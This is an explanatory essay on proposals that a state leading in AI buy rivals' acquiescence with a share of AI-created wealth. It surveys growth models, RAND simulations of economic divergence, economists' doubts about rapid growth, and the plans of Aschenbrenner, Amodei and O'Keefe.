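# Offering Rivals a Share of AI-Created Wealth in Return for Their Acquiescence

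## The lead, the offer and the rival's alternatives

Some writers on AI strategy propose that a state which gains a very large economic lead from artificial intelligence should use part of the new wealth to buy its rivals' acceptance of that lead, instead of imposing it by force. Suppose that the United States automates most of its offices, laboratories and factories several years before China can, and that American output grows tenfold. The United States then offers China a guaranteed income of 5 percent of that output every year, on condition that China does not attack or sabotage American data centres or otherwise try to block the American advance. The yearly payment would equal half of American annual output before the boom, so China would be considerably richer than it is now. But the United States would still have several times China's output, and might one day stop paying.

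In such a bargain, the leader is the state or coalition ahead in AI, and the rival is the state whose acceptance it seeks. In return for a share of the wealth AI creates, the rival acquiesces, meaning it decides not to attack, sabotage or try to block the leader's advance.

### Two routes to a decisive lead

Most of these proposals assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Definitions vary in ways that matter economically. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, cites two. The charter of the AI company OpenAI defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while the economists Korinek and Suh require AI to perform every task humans can, including manual work such as plumbing.

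Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Official language in 2026 has blurred that meaning. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" as the name for the technology in general.

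The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the largest possible lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" their holder "to achieve complete world domination". The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also requires that the holder be able to keep its position indefinitely.

The more familiar accounts of how a state could get there are military. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects AI to produce new weapons, cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who belongs to this school, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. Patell and Guest are much less sure, because a series of demanding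 technical conditions would have to hold at once for an attacker to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level.

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, describes the economic route in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025): if growth feeds on itself after AGI, the leading country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Sytsma's related concept, decisive economic advantage, is a situation in which better AI, wider use of AI and new investment reinforce one another, so that the income gap keeps widening until nothing the follower can feasibly do will restore the balance. Sytsma treats this as a capacity for dominance, separate from any political intention to dominate.

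A state can have an economic advantage over its rival without a military one. It may outproduce the rival a hundred times over and still have no reliable defence against its missiles. Davidson deliberately sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop one country from pulling ahead, but that question matters a great deal to a leader that hasn't solved the military problem. Offering rivals a share of the wealth is one possible way to dissuade them from using force.

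### What a state can do when it expects to lose

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has examined the choice from the rival's side. Belfield imagines a state that fears for its interests or values because it has convincing evidence of a more than 75 percent chance that another state will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. It can acquiesce, seek an agreement before deployment, or threaten coercive action. Belfield assumes that a single powerful system arrives rather suddenly, that governments control it, and that the state falling behind knows how far ahead the other is. Belfield finds a gradual arrival more plausible but assumes a sudden one because it makes the tensions sharper.

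Acquiescence means accepting the other side's deployment and doing little beyond trying to persuade. It carries no risk of war, but it leaves everything to the deployer, who may skimp on safety, misuse the system or permanently lock in its own values. Belfield expects low- and middle-income countries to acquiesce but doubts that great powers would. He cites the political scientist Graham Allison's count that 12 of 16 historical challenges to a dominant power ended in war. Some great powers have acquiesced, though. The Soviet Union accepted its own dissolution without a major war, Britain gave way to American hegemony, and the United States let the Soviet Union acquire the atomic bomb when only America had one and could have attacked with it.

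An agreement before deployment would settle when and how the leader may use its system. Belfield envisages two clauses. One forbids deployment until the developer can prove that the system is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. The other lists the purposes that the system may serve. Most states could accept medical research, but fundamental physics is harder to agree on because it might yield weapons as well as energy. Such a treaty avoids both war and unilateral deployment. However, the parties might never reach one, or the state left behind might sign and then be unable to tell whether the other side complies. Belfield suggests inspecting data centres, counting chips, and using electronic locks that open only with both states' consent, but is unsure whether these measures would be enough.

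Coercion ranges from sanctions to sabotage to military strikes. A state can threaten it without anyone else's consent, but it risks an escalation that neither side intended. Belfield's example is Iran's nuclear programme, which by the time of writing had drawn sanctions, the Stuxnet cyberattack and the threat of Israeli air strikes. Stuxnet destroyed a significant share of Iran's centrifuges but may only have delayed the programme. Belfield concludes that an agreement before deployment is probably the least bad of the three options.

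Researchers disagree about how likely a nuclear power is to coerce a rival over AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage, and that capable states would threaten to sabotage the projects they feared. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons for doubt. Policymakers with no experience of such a technology may dismiss it as science fiction, cyberattacks may fail to stop a programme, and it is hard to picture either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. The paper concedes that either country might still risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

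In Sytsma's simulations, however, a follower that intervenes while the economic gap is still small gets far more for its effort than one that waits. Coercion would therefore achieve the most for the effort when, according to the sceptical argument, leaders are least inclined to see a danger. Leaders could also overestimate the danger. Patell and Guest point out that a government could fear a decisive advantage even if none is technically achievable, and that a government that thinks its country's survival is at stake might accept a risk of nuclear war.

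An offer of AI wealth combines two of Belfield's courses. The rival stands aside, as in acquiescence, but gets paid for it, and the leader keeps the freedom over its own AI that Belfield's treaty would restrict. The size of the payment depends on how much the rival can hurt the leader. If the rival couldn't hurt the leader, it would have to acquiesce for nothing, and the leader would have no selfish reason to pay. A rival that can still do serious damage would get more without a deal, so the leader must offer it more than that. The rival may lose this leverage. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) sketches a future in which the great powers make no early bargain, one of them pulls ahead, and "the losers end up empty-handed".

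### What the leader can offer, and to whom

Benefit sharing means giving other states money, goods or technology derived from advanced AI, or access to the AI itself. Rivalry is only one reason for it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists motives including inclusive growth, technological self-determination and geopolitical strategy. Power sharing goes further by giving other states a say in how the leader builds and uses advanced AI.

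Michel Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power by the effect on the balance of power between giver and receiver. Financial aid, disaster insurance and monitored access to an American model leave that balance roughly unchanged, and Washington could cut off the access at any time. A veto over deployment, offensive military technology or the weights of a leading model (the numbers needed to run it) would shift the balance. Justen admits that the line is blurry, since a very lucrative payment that the giver cannot revoke begins to look like power. A guaranteed income for China would be hard to classify. Beijing would depend on Washington's goodwill if Washington could stop the payments, but with irrevocable payments it could fund weapons or its own AI.

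Whether a rival accepts also depends on what the leader wants in return. Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to halt its own development of extremely advanced AI, because the United States could default after China had given up its programme. Asking a rival to refrain from sabotage while it continues building its own systems is a smaller demand, and would presumably require a smaller offer.

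The leader wants forbearance from its main rival, but its offers to third states are mostly meant to secure cooperation, such as supplies for its chip industry, support for export controls, and rules that keep dangerous systems from spreading. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes access to chips the main inducement. Under this plan, a country could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI. The United States and its allies would also build frontier systems in a joint project, and agreements with adversaries would come in that project's last phase.

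These third states have their own interests in any bargain between the leader and its main rival. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that if Washington uses benefit sharing to reinforce its hegemony, power may concentrate further in the United States and China, while countries of the Global Majority, roughly the world outside the rich West, gain little access to AI and little leverage. A private settlement between leader and rival could have the same result.

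Whether such a settlement could work depends partly on whether the rival would believe the offer. The rival would be giving up its chance to interfere now in return for payments that fall due later, when the leader is stronger and has less to fear from breaking its word. Economic growth makes this problem worse. Patell and Guest observe that sums considered very large today might seem trivial in a much richer world. A financial penalty that looks painful at signing may therefore not deter a breach when payments fall due.

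Acceptance may not make the lead decisive. It would remove the rival's resistance, an obstacle that Davidson's growth argument leaves out. But the payments, and any technology that comes with them, would strengthen the rival. If the leader has to share a great deal to win consent, it may no longer outgrow the state it is paying.

### AI and the two powers in late 2026

No state yet has the kind of lead that these proposals presuppose. Davidson puts the United States' share of world output at about a quarter. US AI models are ahead of China's, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, puts China eight months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a figure of up to nine months and pointed to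 export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the smallest on record.

A gap in months and a gap in scores need not contradict each other, because a model from eight months earlier may trail by only a few points on a test where the best models already come close to full marks. Neither gap measures how widely each economy uses AI or how much hardware it has to run it on. Sytsma's model tracks both, along with the quality of the technology. China's strength is also spread across more companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones.

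The American position looks firmer in hardware. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence. Chinese orders were few, and Bessent said China's own chip industry was "probably many years behind". The Commerce Department tightened the controls again that same week, including those on foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

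The United States and China are talking while they compete. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though CBS News reported no major breakthroughs. They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. They are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

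None of these steps gives either country a share in the other's AI wealth, and this may be a poor time to offer one. CFR argues that fear of falling further behind drives Beijing's AI priorities, and that Beijing still believes it can close the gap. A government that expects to catch up has little reason to accept a small share in return for its acquiescence.

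## How a lead in AI could turn into an overwhelming share of world output

### Growth that feeds on itself

Whether a country that trails in AI can catch up depends partly on how AI affects economic growth. In recent history, growth has been roughly exponential, with output doubling about every 30 years. Two countries that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size, so if the American economy is eight times as large as Britain's today, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

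In an article Forethought published in August 2025, Tom Davidson argues that AGI would end this stability. Today a country can spend its output on more machines, but it can't buy a larger population. Once AI and robots can do both cognitive and physical work, a country can spend output on more labour as well. The added labour produces more output, which pays for still more labour. Growth then becomes superexponential, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising.

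Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is the strength of the feedback. In this equation, the growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. Output becomes infinite when kY₀t reaches 1. Real output can't do that, and Davidson expects growth to stop when technology reaches its limits, so the equation can only describe the period of acceleration.

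Suppose that two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, and that k is 1/600. The larger one initially grows at 10 percent a year, and its output diverges to infinity at year 10. The smaller one initially grows at just under 7 percent a year, and its output would diverge at year 15.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
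| 8 | 300 | 86 | 78% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller economy keeps growing, and by year 9.9 its output has almost tripled, but its share of total output has fallen from 40 percent to 2 percent. It stays exactly five years behind the larger economy, reaching in year 5 the output of 60 that the larger economy started with. A five-year lag makes a modest difference when growth is slow, but by year 9 the larger economy is doubling its output in six months, so the same lag produces a much larger gap in output.

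A lead in AI could turn into an overwhelming share of world output even if growth never approaches infinity. Davidson considers a leader whose output is 50 percent larger than the follower's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 percent. If output comes to double every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower. Davidson thinks labour and infrastructure could eventually double within weeks.

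### What could hold the leader back

The two economies in the example don't trade. If they did, Davidson argues, they would grow more like a single economy, and the largest trading bloc would have the advantage. If the United States, which produces a quarter of world output, cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, the rest of the world would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others.

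Davidson thinks a leader in AI could come to produce an overwhelming share of world output. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share rose from about 1 percent to 8 percent. The United States now produces one unit of output for every three produced elsewhere, and a similar eightfold increase would make that eight for every three, or 73 percent of the total. The same calculation gives China two thirds. The analogy is loose, since Britain's rise took four centuries and left it far short of half. An alliance would need a smaller increase. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce 50.5 percent of world output, though losing any one of them would bring the bloc below half.

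Even a leader with more than half of world output can't make everything it needs. Chip manufacturing depends on work done in many countries, including by ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its majority and, if output were doubling every year, would make up the loss in about 19 months. It could also end trade gradually, or threaten to end it to negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

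This reply depends on both sides losing the same proportion of their output. Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and loses two thirds of it, while the rest of the world loses only half of its own. Both sides now produce the same amount, and the leader has lost its majority. A rival that controls scarce supplies therefore has some leverage even if it would never use force.

The objection Davidson finds hardest to answer is technological diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology through trade, copying, leaks or theft. The leader has to make discoveries itself, while rivals can copy them. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, a single graph of its performance made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods. Physical products such as robots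 are also hard to protect, because a rival can reverse-engineer them from only a few copies.

Ordinary trade might spread the technology even faster. After AGI, the United States would have abundant cognitive labour, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers would still be elsewhere. In Davidson's example, American AI systems teach German workers to build robots in existing German factories, and those robots then build the next generation in Germany. If several American AI companies compete for the business, German manufacturers may also keep most of the profit.

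To prevent this, Washington would have to ban sales that make Americans richer. Davidson can imagine an American-led bloc doing so to outgrow authoritarian countries, and regards export controls on AI chips as a first step. He can also imagine such a ban after a coup, if a small group used obedient AI systems to run the economy. A single company would find it easier to refuse such sales, but it would start with far less physical capital. A company with $1 trillion of machinery and nine months before competitors caught up would have to double that machinery every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. Davidson thinks this is unlikely, though not impossible.

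Diffusion also takes time, and a given delay matters more when growth is fast. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind the leader and distinguishes two measures of the gap. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. In the example of 60 and 40, both are five years, because the smaller economy copies nothing. With diffusion, the follower makes the same progress faster than the leader did, so the catch-up time can be much shorter than the lag. But if the follower needs six months to copy a product and the leader replaces it within three, copying doesn't close the gap. Much depends on how good the follower's own AI is at copying, and on whether the leader's companies sell the follower their best systems.

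The last objection is that forming a bloc to outgrow everyone else sets a precedent for splitting the bloc later. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer a rule that nobody leaves anyone behind. Davidson replies that some would take the risk, as coup plotters do, and that AI might let the members bind themselves never to split. He puts more weight on two other replies. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and if the leader is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

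The reply about a single country is convincing only for a country that already produces more than half of world output by itself. An alliance would have to trust its members' ideology or promises. Smaller allies might then have their own reasons for wanting the main rival included in a settlement.

Davidson concludes that the United States, China or a bloc led by either could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He doesn't know whether any of them would make that effort.

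### Resources in space

Davidson's second argument concerns resources that nobody yet controls. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that could collect the rest might increase its output a billionfold, if raw materials didn't run short. It could use a temporary lead to claim most of the solar system before anyone else got there.

A country with 60 percent of world output might still get only 60 percent of these resources. Other countries would have good reason to resist the leader taking everything if they expected it to dominate them later. The leader would get more than its proportional share if early arrivals could shut out later ones, or if it could convince other countries that it would respect their sovereignty. Davidson leaves open whether either condition would hold.

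Even dividing the solar system in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose faster technological progress has given the leader 90 percent of world output. Once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, other countries can catch up, and its share falls. But if it has claimed 90 percent of the solar system by then, the others will still have far fewer resources after matching its technology. A rival offered a yearly income from the leader's economy would therefore also want to know who gets to claim what in space.

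### A model with copying and scarce hardware

Davidson's equation leaves out diffusion, the factor he is least sure about, but Sytsma's RAND model includes it. The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: the quality of their AI technology, how much their economies use it (deployment), and the hardware available to run it. Some versions also track a gap in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery. Sytsma measures each gap in logarithms, so zero means parity.

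Once the leader's initial head start is over, and if hardware is plentiful, the technology gap Δx and the deployment gap Δz change at these yearly rates:

Δx′ = λxΔx + βΔz

Δz′ = ρΔx + λzΔz

The coefficient β measures how much developers learn about improving AI from its wider use, and ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use. The two λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. If λx is negative, diffusion closes the technology gap; a value of −0.14 would halve it in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps its owner build still better AI, a process often called an intelligence explosion.

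A lead can grow without an intelligence explosion. When both λ terms are negative, the gaps still widen if βρ is greater than λxλz. Suppose each gap would shrink by roughly 20 percent a year on its own, so both λ terms are −0.2. Their product is 0.04, so the lead grows if β and ρ are both above 0.2. Wider use then improves the leader's AI faster than the follower can copy it.

Scarce hardware limits this process at first, because a country can't run more AI than its chips and data centres allow. But a richer country can buy more hardware. Sytsma considers four cases, in which hardware is either plentiful or scarce and investment is either quick or slow.

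| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment responds quickly** | The loop between better AI and wider use decides whether the gap widens, and incomes follow at once. | Scarcity slows the leader, unless its extra income buys hardware fast enough to keep the lead growing. |
| **Investment responds slowly** | The same loop decides the outcome, but the income gap takes longer to appear. | Income, hardware, deployment and technology can still reinforce one another, with delays at each step. |

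Nobody knows how strong these effects would be after AGI. Sytsma therefore ran 4,000 20-year simulations, drawing the settings at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment responded quickly in half of the runs and slowly in the other half.

The two economies converged in about 21 percent of all runs. In 51 percent, the leader's income per person reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. With equal populations, that would give the leader 99 percent of their combined output. The remaining 28 percent diverged slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer. A longer head start hardly changed how many runs converged, but it made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, 46 percent of runs with a 3-month head start reached the hundredfold gap, compared with 62 percent of those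 with a 24-month head start.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not the real-world odds of such an outcome. The simulations draw λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means five eighths of them assume an intelligence explosion. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 made this assumption. Of the other 82, reinvestment in hardware drove 80, and the loop between better AI and wider use drove 2.

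The upper limit of 0.50 is a guess. It assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed after others have copied what they can. At the other end of the range, the technology gap takes a little over two years to halve. Chinese AI companies have recently trailed American ones by less than a year, so diffusion in AI may be faster than in any of the simulations.

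For simplicity, the model also assumes that AGI can replace human workers in every task and stays under human control. Each economy produces a single good, savings rates are fixed, and the two sides don't explicitly trade. The model also assumes that the strength of diffusion does not change with the size of the gap. Sytsma notes that if diffusion grew stronger as the follower had more to copy, the gap would become very large and then stop widening.

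The model also takes the leader as given. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the American and Chinese economies, suggests that the order could change. The United States stays ahead as long as AI mainly assists people. Once AI agents produce goods and services on their own, output depends more on the number and capability of a country's agents, and China gains ground because both are rising quickly there.

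Poorer countries may already be falling behind in deployment. The AI company Anthropic (2025) found that usage was generally higher in richer countries, at 4.6 times the level expected from population in Singapore and 2.9 times in Canada. It warned that if productivity gains follow the same pattern, they could reverse the recent narrowing of income gaps between countries.

### What a late intervention can achieve

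Sytsma also tested two ways the follower could respond to a growing gap. For each run that ended in a hundredfold gap, the follower intervened when the leader's income reached five times its own. Full-stack denial combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on supply chains and infrastructure. Ecosystem containment uses technical standards, government purchasing rules and limits on access to platforms to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the percentage of hundredfold gaps that each response prevented within the 20 years.

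| Intervention | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, medium strength | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, medium strength | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

In runs with an intelligence explosion, when strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by little more than a year on average. If the follower instead began strong denial while the gap was still small, it prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in these runs.

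The interventions do poorly in these runs partly because they are mild. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, for example from 0.30 to 0.24, and the leader's technological growth remains self-reinforcing. Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs, which is less likely when the leader makes the best chips.

Neither set of measures includes cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres, and the model leaves out military competition. It therefore shows only how a follower's economic leverage might fade.

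### Why many economists expect no such acceleration

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and members of the public about the American economy. The median economist predicted annual growth of about 2.5 percent, somewhat above the usual official forecasts. In a rapid scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist still expected growth of only 3.5 percent.

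The economists put the chance of the rapid scenario at 14 percent, according to a summary of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They were unsure how fast the economy would grow if it happened, and their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 percent. Davidson's argument needs output to double every two years, which means growth of about 41 percent a year, far above even the top of that range.

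The economists pointed out that earlier inventions such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. The survey closed in February 2026, so it predates most of this year's AI models. But Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive, so better models alone may not change many minds.

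According to a theory of weak links, growth could be slow even if AI is extremely capable. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that every task in the economy is essential. If machines did all tasks but one in unlimited quantities, the remaining task would still limit total output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly but needs a person to decide which matrix to invert.

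Past growth fits this theory. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, cars and computers. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet there has been no lasting rise in the growth rate. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, replacing all cognitive labour with AI raises output by 19 percent in total, which is a large gain but far from enough to make one country dominant.

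Yet the theory doesn't rule out Davidson's scenario. In Jones and Tonetti's projections, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. But if AI makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

The dispute is therefore largely about whether AI will take over every task, and how soon. AI that met OpenAI's definition of AGI, which covers only most valuable work, could leave weak links in place for decades. Korinek and Suh's definition, which Sytsma's main model uses, covers every task and so would leave none. In an appendix, Sytsma allows AI to be an imperfect substitute for human labour and finds that extreme divergence remains possible, but doesn't examine the case in which a shortage of human labour caps output.

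### What the growth path means for an offer

If growth does accelerate, the leader could double the follower's income with a shrinking share of its own output. In the example of 60 and 40, doubling it would cost the leader half of its output in year 5, a sixth in year 9, and only 2 percent in year 9.9. (These figures ignore any help that the payments would give to the follower's own growth.) Restoring the follower's original 40 percent share would be far more expensive, costing the leader 39 percent of its output in year 9.9.

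The growth that makes the leader rich enough to be generous also gives the rival reason to be afraid. As the leader becomes able to easily afford doubling the rival's income, the rival's share of world output falls towards zero. The rival also loses economic power to interfere, so the leader has less reason to keep its promises.

A rival that expects this course of events should want to negotiate early. But the early years of an acceleration may look much like ordinary growth. In the example, the leader's share rises only from 60 to 67 percent in the first five years. A government that shares the economists' view would see no reason to hurry, and might turn down an offer while it still had the power to demand a better one.

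## Proposals to offer rivals a deal from a position of strength

### An offer to China once it has lost the race

If a rival doesn't believe that it is losing, the leader could wait to offer a deal until it does. Leopold Aschenbrenner recommends this in Situational Awareness, a series of essays from 2024. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to win the race to superintelligence. Once it is clear that they will, the United States would offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety norms and a nonproliferation regime to keep the most dangerous AI systems from spreading.

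Aschenbrenner thinks that adversaries who know they can't win will have no choice but to negotiate. The leader would gain too, because a deal could avert a tense standoff or a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage its AI programme. The offer carries an implicit threat, because he also wants the United States to use its lead, which he expects to be militarily decisive, to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. If China refused the deal, it would probably be held to those norms without receiving the benefits.

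The timing is difficult, however. Aschenbrenner also expects a limited period, before the leader's advantage becomes irreversible, in which its rivals will have a strong incentive to disable its data centres. The offer has to reach Beijing during that period, because before it the Chinese government may still expect to win, and after it China will have lost its leverage. Plan A proposes settling the division before either side is far ahead, which would avoid this problem.

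Aschenbrenner gives two years as an example of a healthy lead and says that two months would leave no margin for safety. Recent estimates put the American lead at eight or nine months. He also warns that poor security at American laboratories would let China steal their methods or even their finished models, and that even a much larger lead could then disappear quickly.

A promise of noninterference would also be hard to combine with the rest of the deal. To enforce nonproliferation, someone would have to check what China runs in its data centres, which is a form of interference. The promise would also leave the Chinese government free to use AI against its own people. Aschenbrenner himself warns that a dictator with superintelligence could use robotic police and mass surveillance to end any risk of a coup or revolt. Sharing only peaceful benefits may not prevent this, because a general-purpose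 model that helps hospitals could also help the police read private messages.

### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would start making offers earlier and to more countries. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek a clear lead in AI, even if only a temporary one. It would secure its supply chain, expand its AI systems quickly, and deny adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority while offering the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy.

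As the coalition grew, its worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain as everyone else. They would stop competing with the democracies, and in return receive all the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which the developing world's economy grows by 20 percent a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. At that rate, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa, which he puts at about $2,000, would grow sixfold in ten years. He stresses that this won't happen by default, and he is less confident that AI can reduce poverty than that it can produce inventions.

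The bargain is much less attractive to the Chinese government, because the entente also aims to change how autocracies are governed. Amodei hopes that democracies will use AI to get information past censors, and imagines giving dissidents everywhere an AI adviser with superhuman skill at undermining dictators. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) welcomes this as a two-stage plan. First, the democracies would offer China AI-enhanced goods and services on condition that Beijing ends its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and a popular movement would bring about democratic reform. Chinese leaders who read the plan this way would have to weigh the benefits against a greater risk of losing power. If they believed Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference, it would at least remove that fear.

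Amodei's emphasis has since shifted towards pressure. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he lists five defences against the use of AI to seize power:

- Democracies should sell no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party.
- They should use AI to match and outclass autocracies militarily.
- They should forbid their own governments to use AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda.
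- They should help create an international taboo against the worst abuses of AI.
- The public should keep a close watch on AI companies and their ties to government.

None of these defences is an offer to share AI's benefits with an adversary that stops competing. Amodei instead says that a coalition with a predominant position in AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), an interview from the same month, he compared selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

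Amodei also raises the possibility that autocracy becomes unacceptable once powerful AI exists. A coalition that took this view would have little to offer the Chinese leadership. Even a stable balance between several AI powers would worry him, because each could still repress its own people. Aschenbrenner would offer to leave China's political system alone in return for its cooperation, but Amodei's later essay treats that system as a large part of the danger.

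The magazine Current Affairs calls this division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic. It objects that Amodei is helping to strengthen an American military whose commander-in-chief had just invaded another country. Amodei acknowledges that democracies could abuse AI, and compares them to an immune system that may turn on the body it protects. A rival would have to consider the same danger before accepting a permanently weaker position.

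### Deals that depend on chips

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) relies more on control of supplies than on military strength. The United States and its democratic allies would invite other states to join them in three commitments. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, to prevent catastrophes. The states that gain most from AI would share the benefits, and all members would work together to keep high-risk systems from non-members. A state that stayed out or broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips, cloud computing and leading models. The founders can make this threat because together they contribute more than 90 percent of the chip supply chain's value.

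The shared benefits would compensate members for the costs of regulation. O'Keefe wants the recipient countries to take the lead in choosing the benefits. The options include subsidised access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, computing power to run them, and cash. Members would agree on common safety standards and write them into their own laws, and international inspectors and other members would check compliance. O'Keefe thinks this would probably work best if private companies develop most frontier AI, since a government may be reluctant to regulate its own projects.

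O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join. If China builds an independent chip industry, excluding it will be much less effective, and the agreement would be seriously weakened without China. The founders may have some time before that happens, if Chinese chipmaking is as far behind as the US Treasury thinks. But the plan also gives China a reason to hurry, because each advance in its chipmaking would improve the terms on which it could join.

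Justen's essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes using strategic benefit sharing both to attract members to a coalition like O'Keefe's and to secure an American lead large enough for developers to slow down and work on safety. The United States might give competitors AI models built for specific defensive tasks if they credibly agreed to stop some of their riskiest AI development and not to steal American models. It might also give money and protection to Taiwan and other allies in exchange for chip supplies and stronger sanctions against competitors. A competitor that rejected its own offer would then be affected by the deal with the allies.

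Justen argues that such deals could backfire, because a state that expects payment for slowing down its AI programme has a reason to speed it up first, so that it has more to bargain with.

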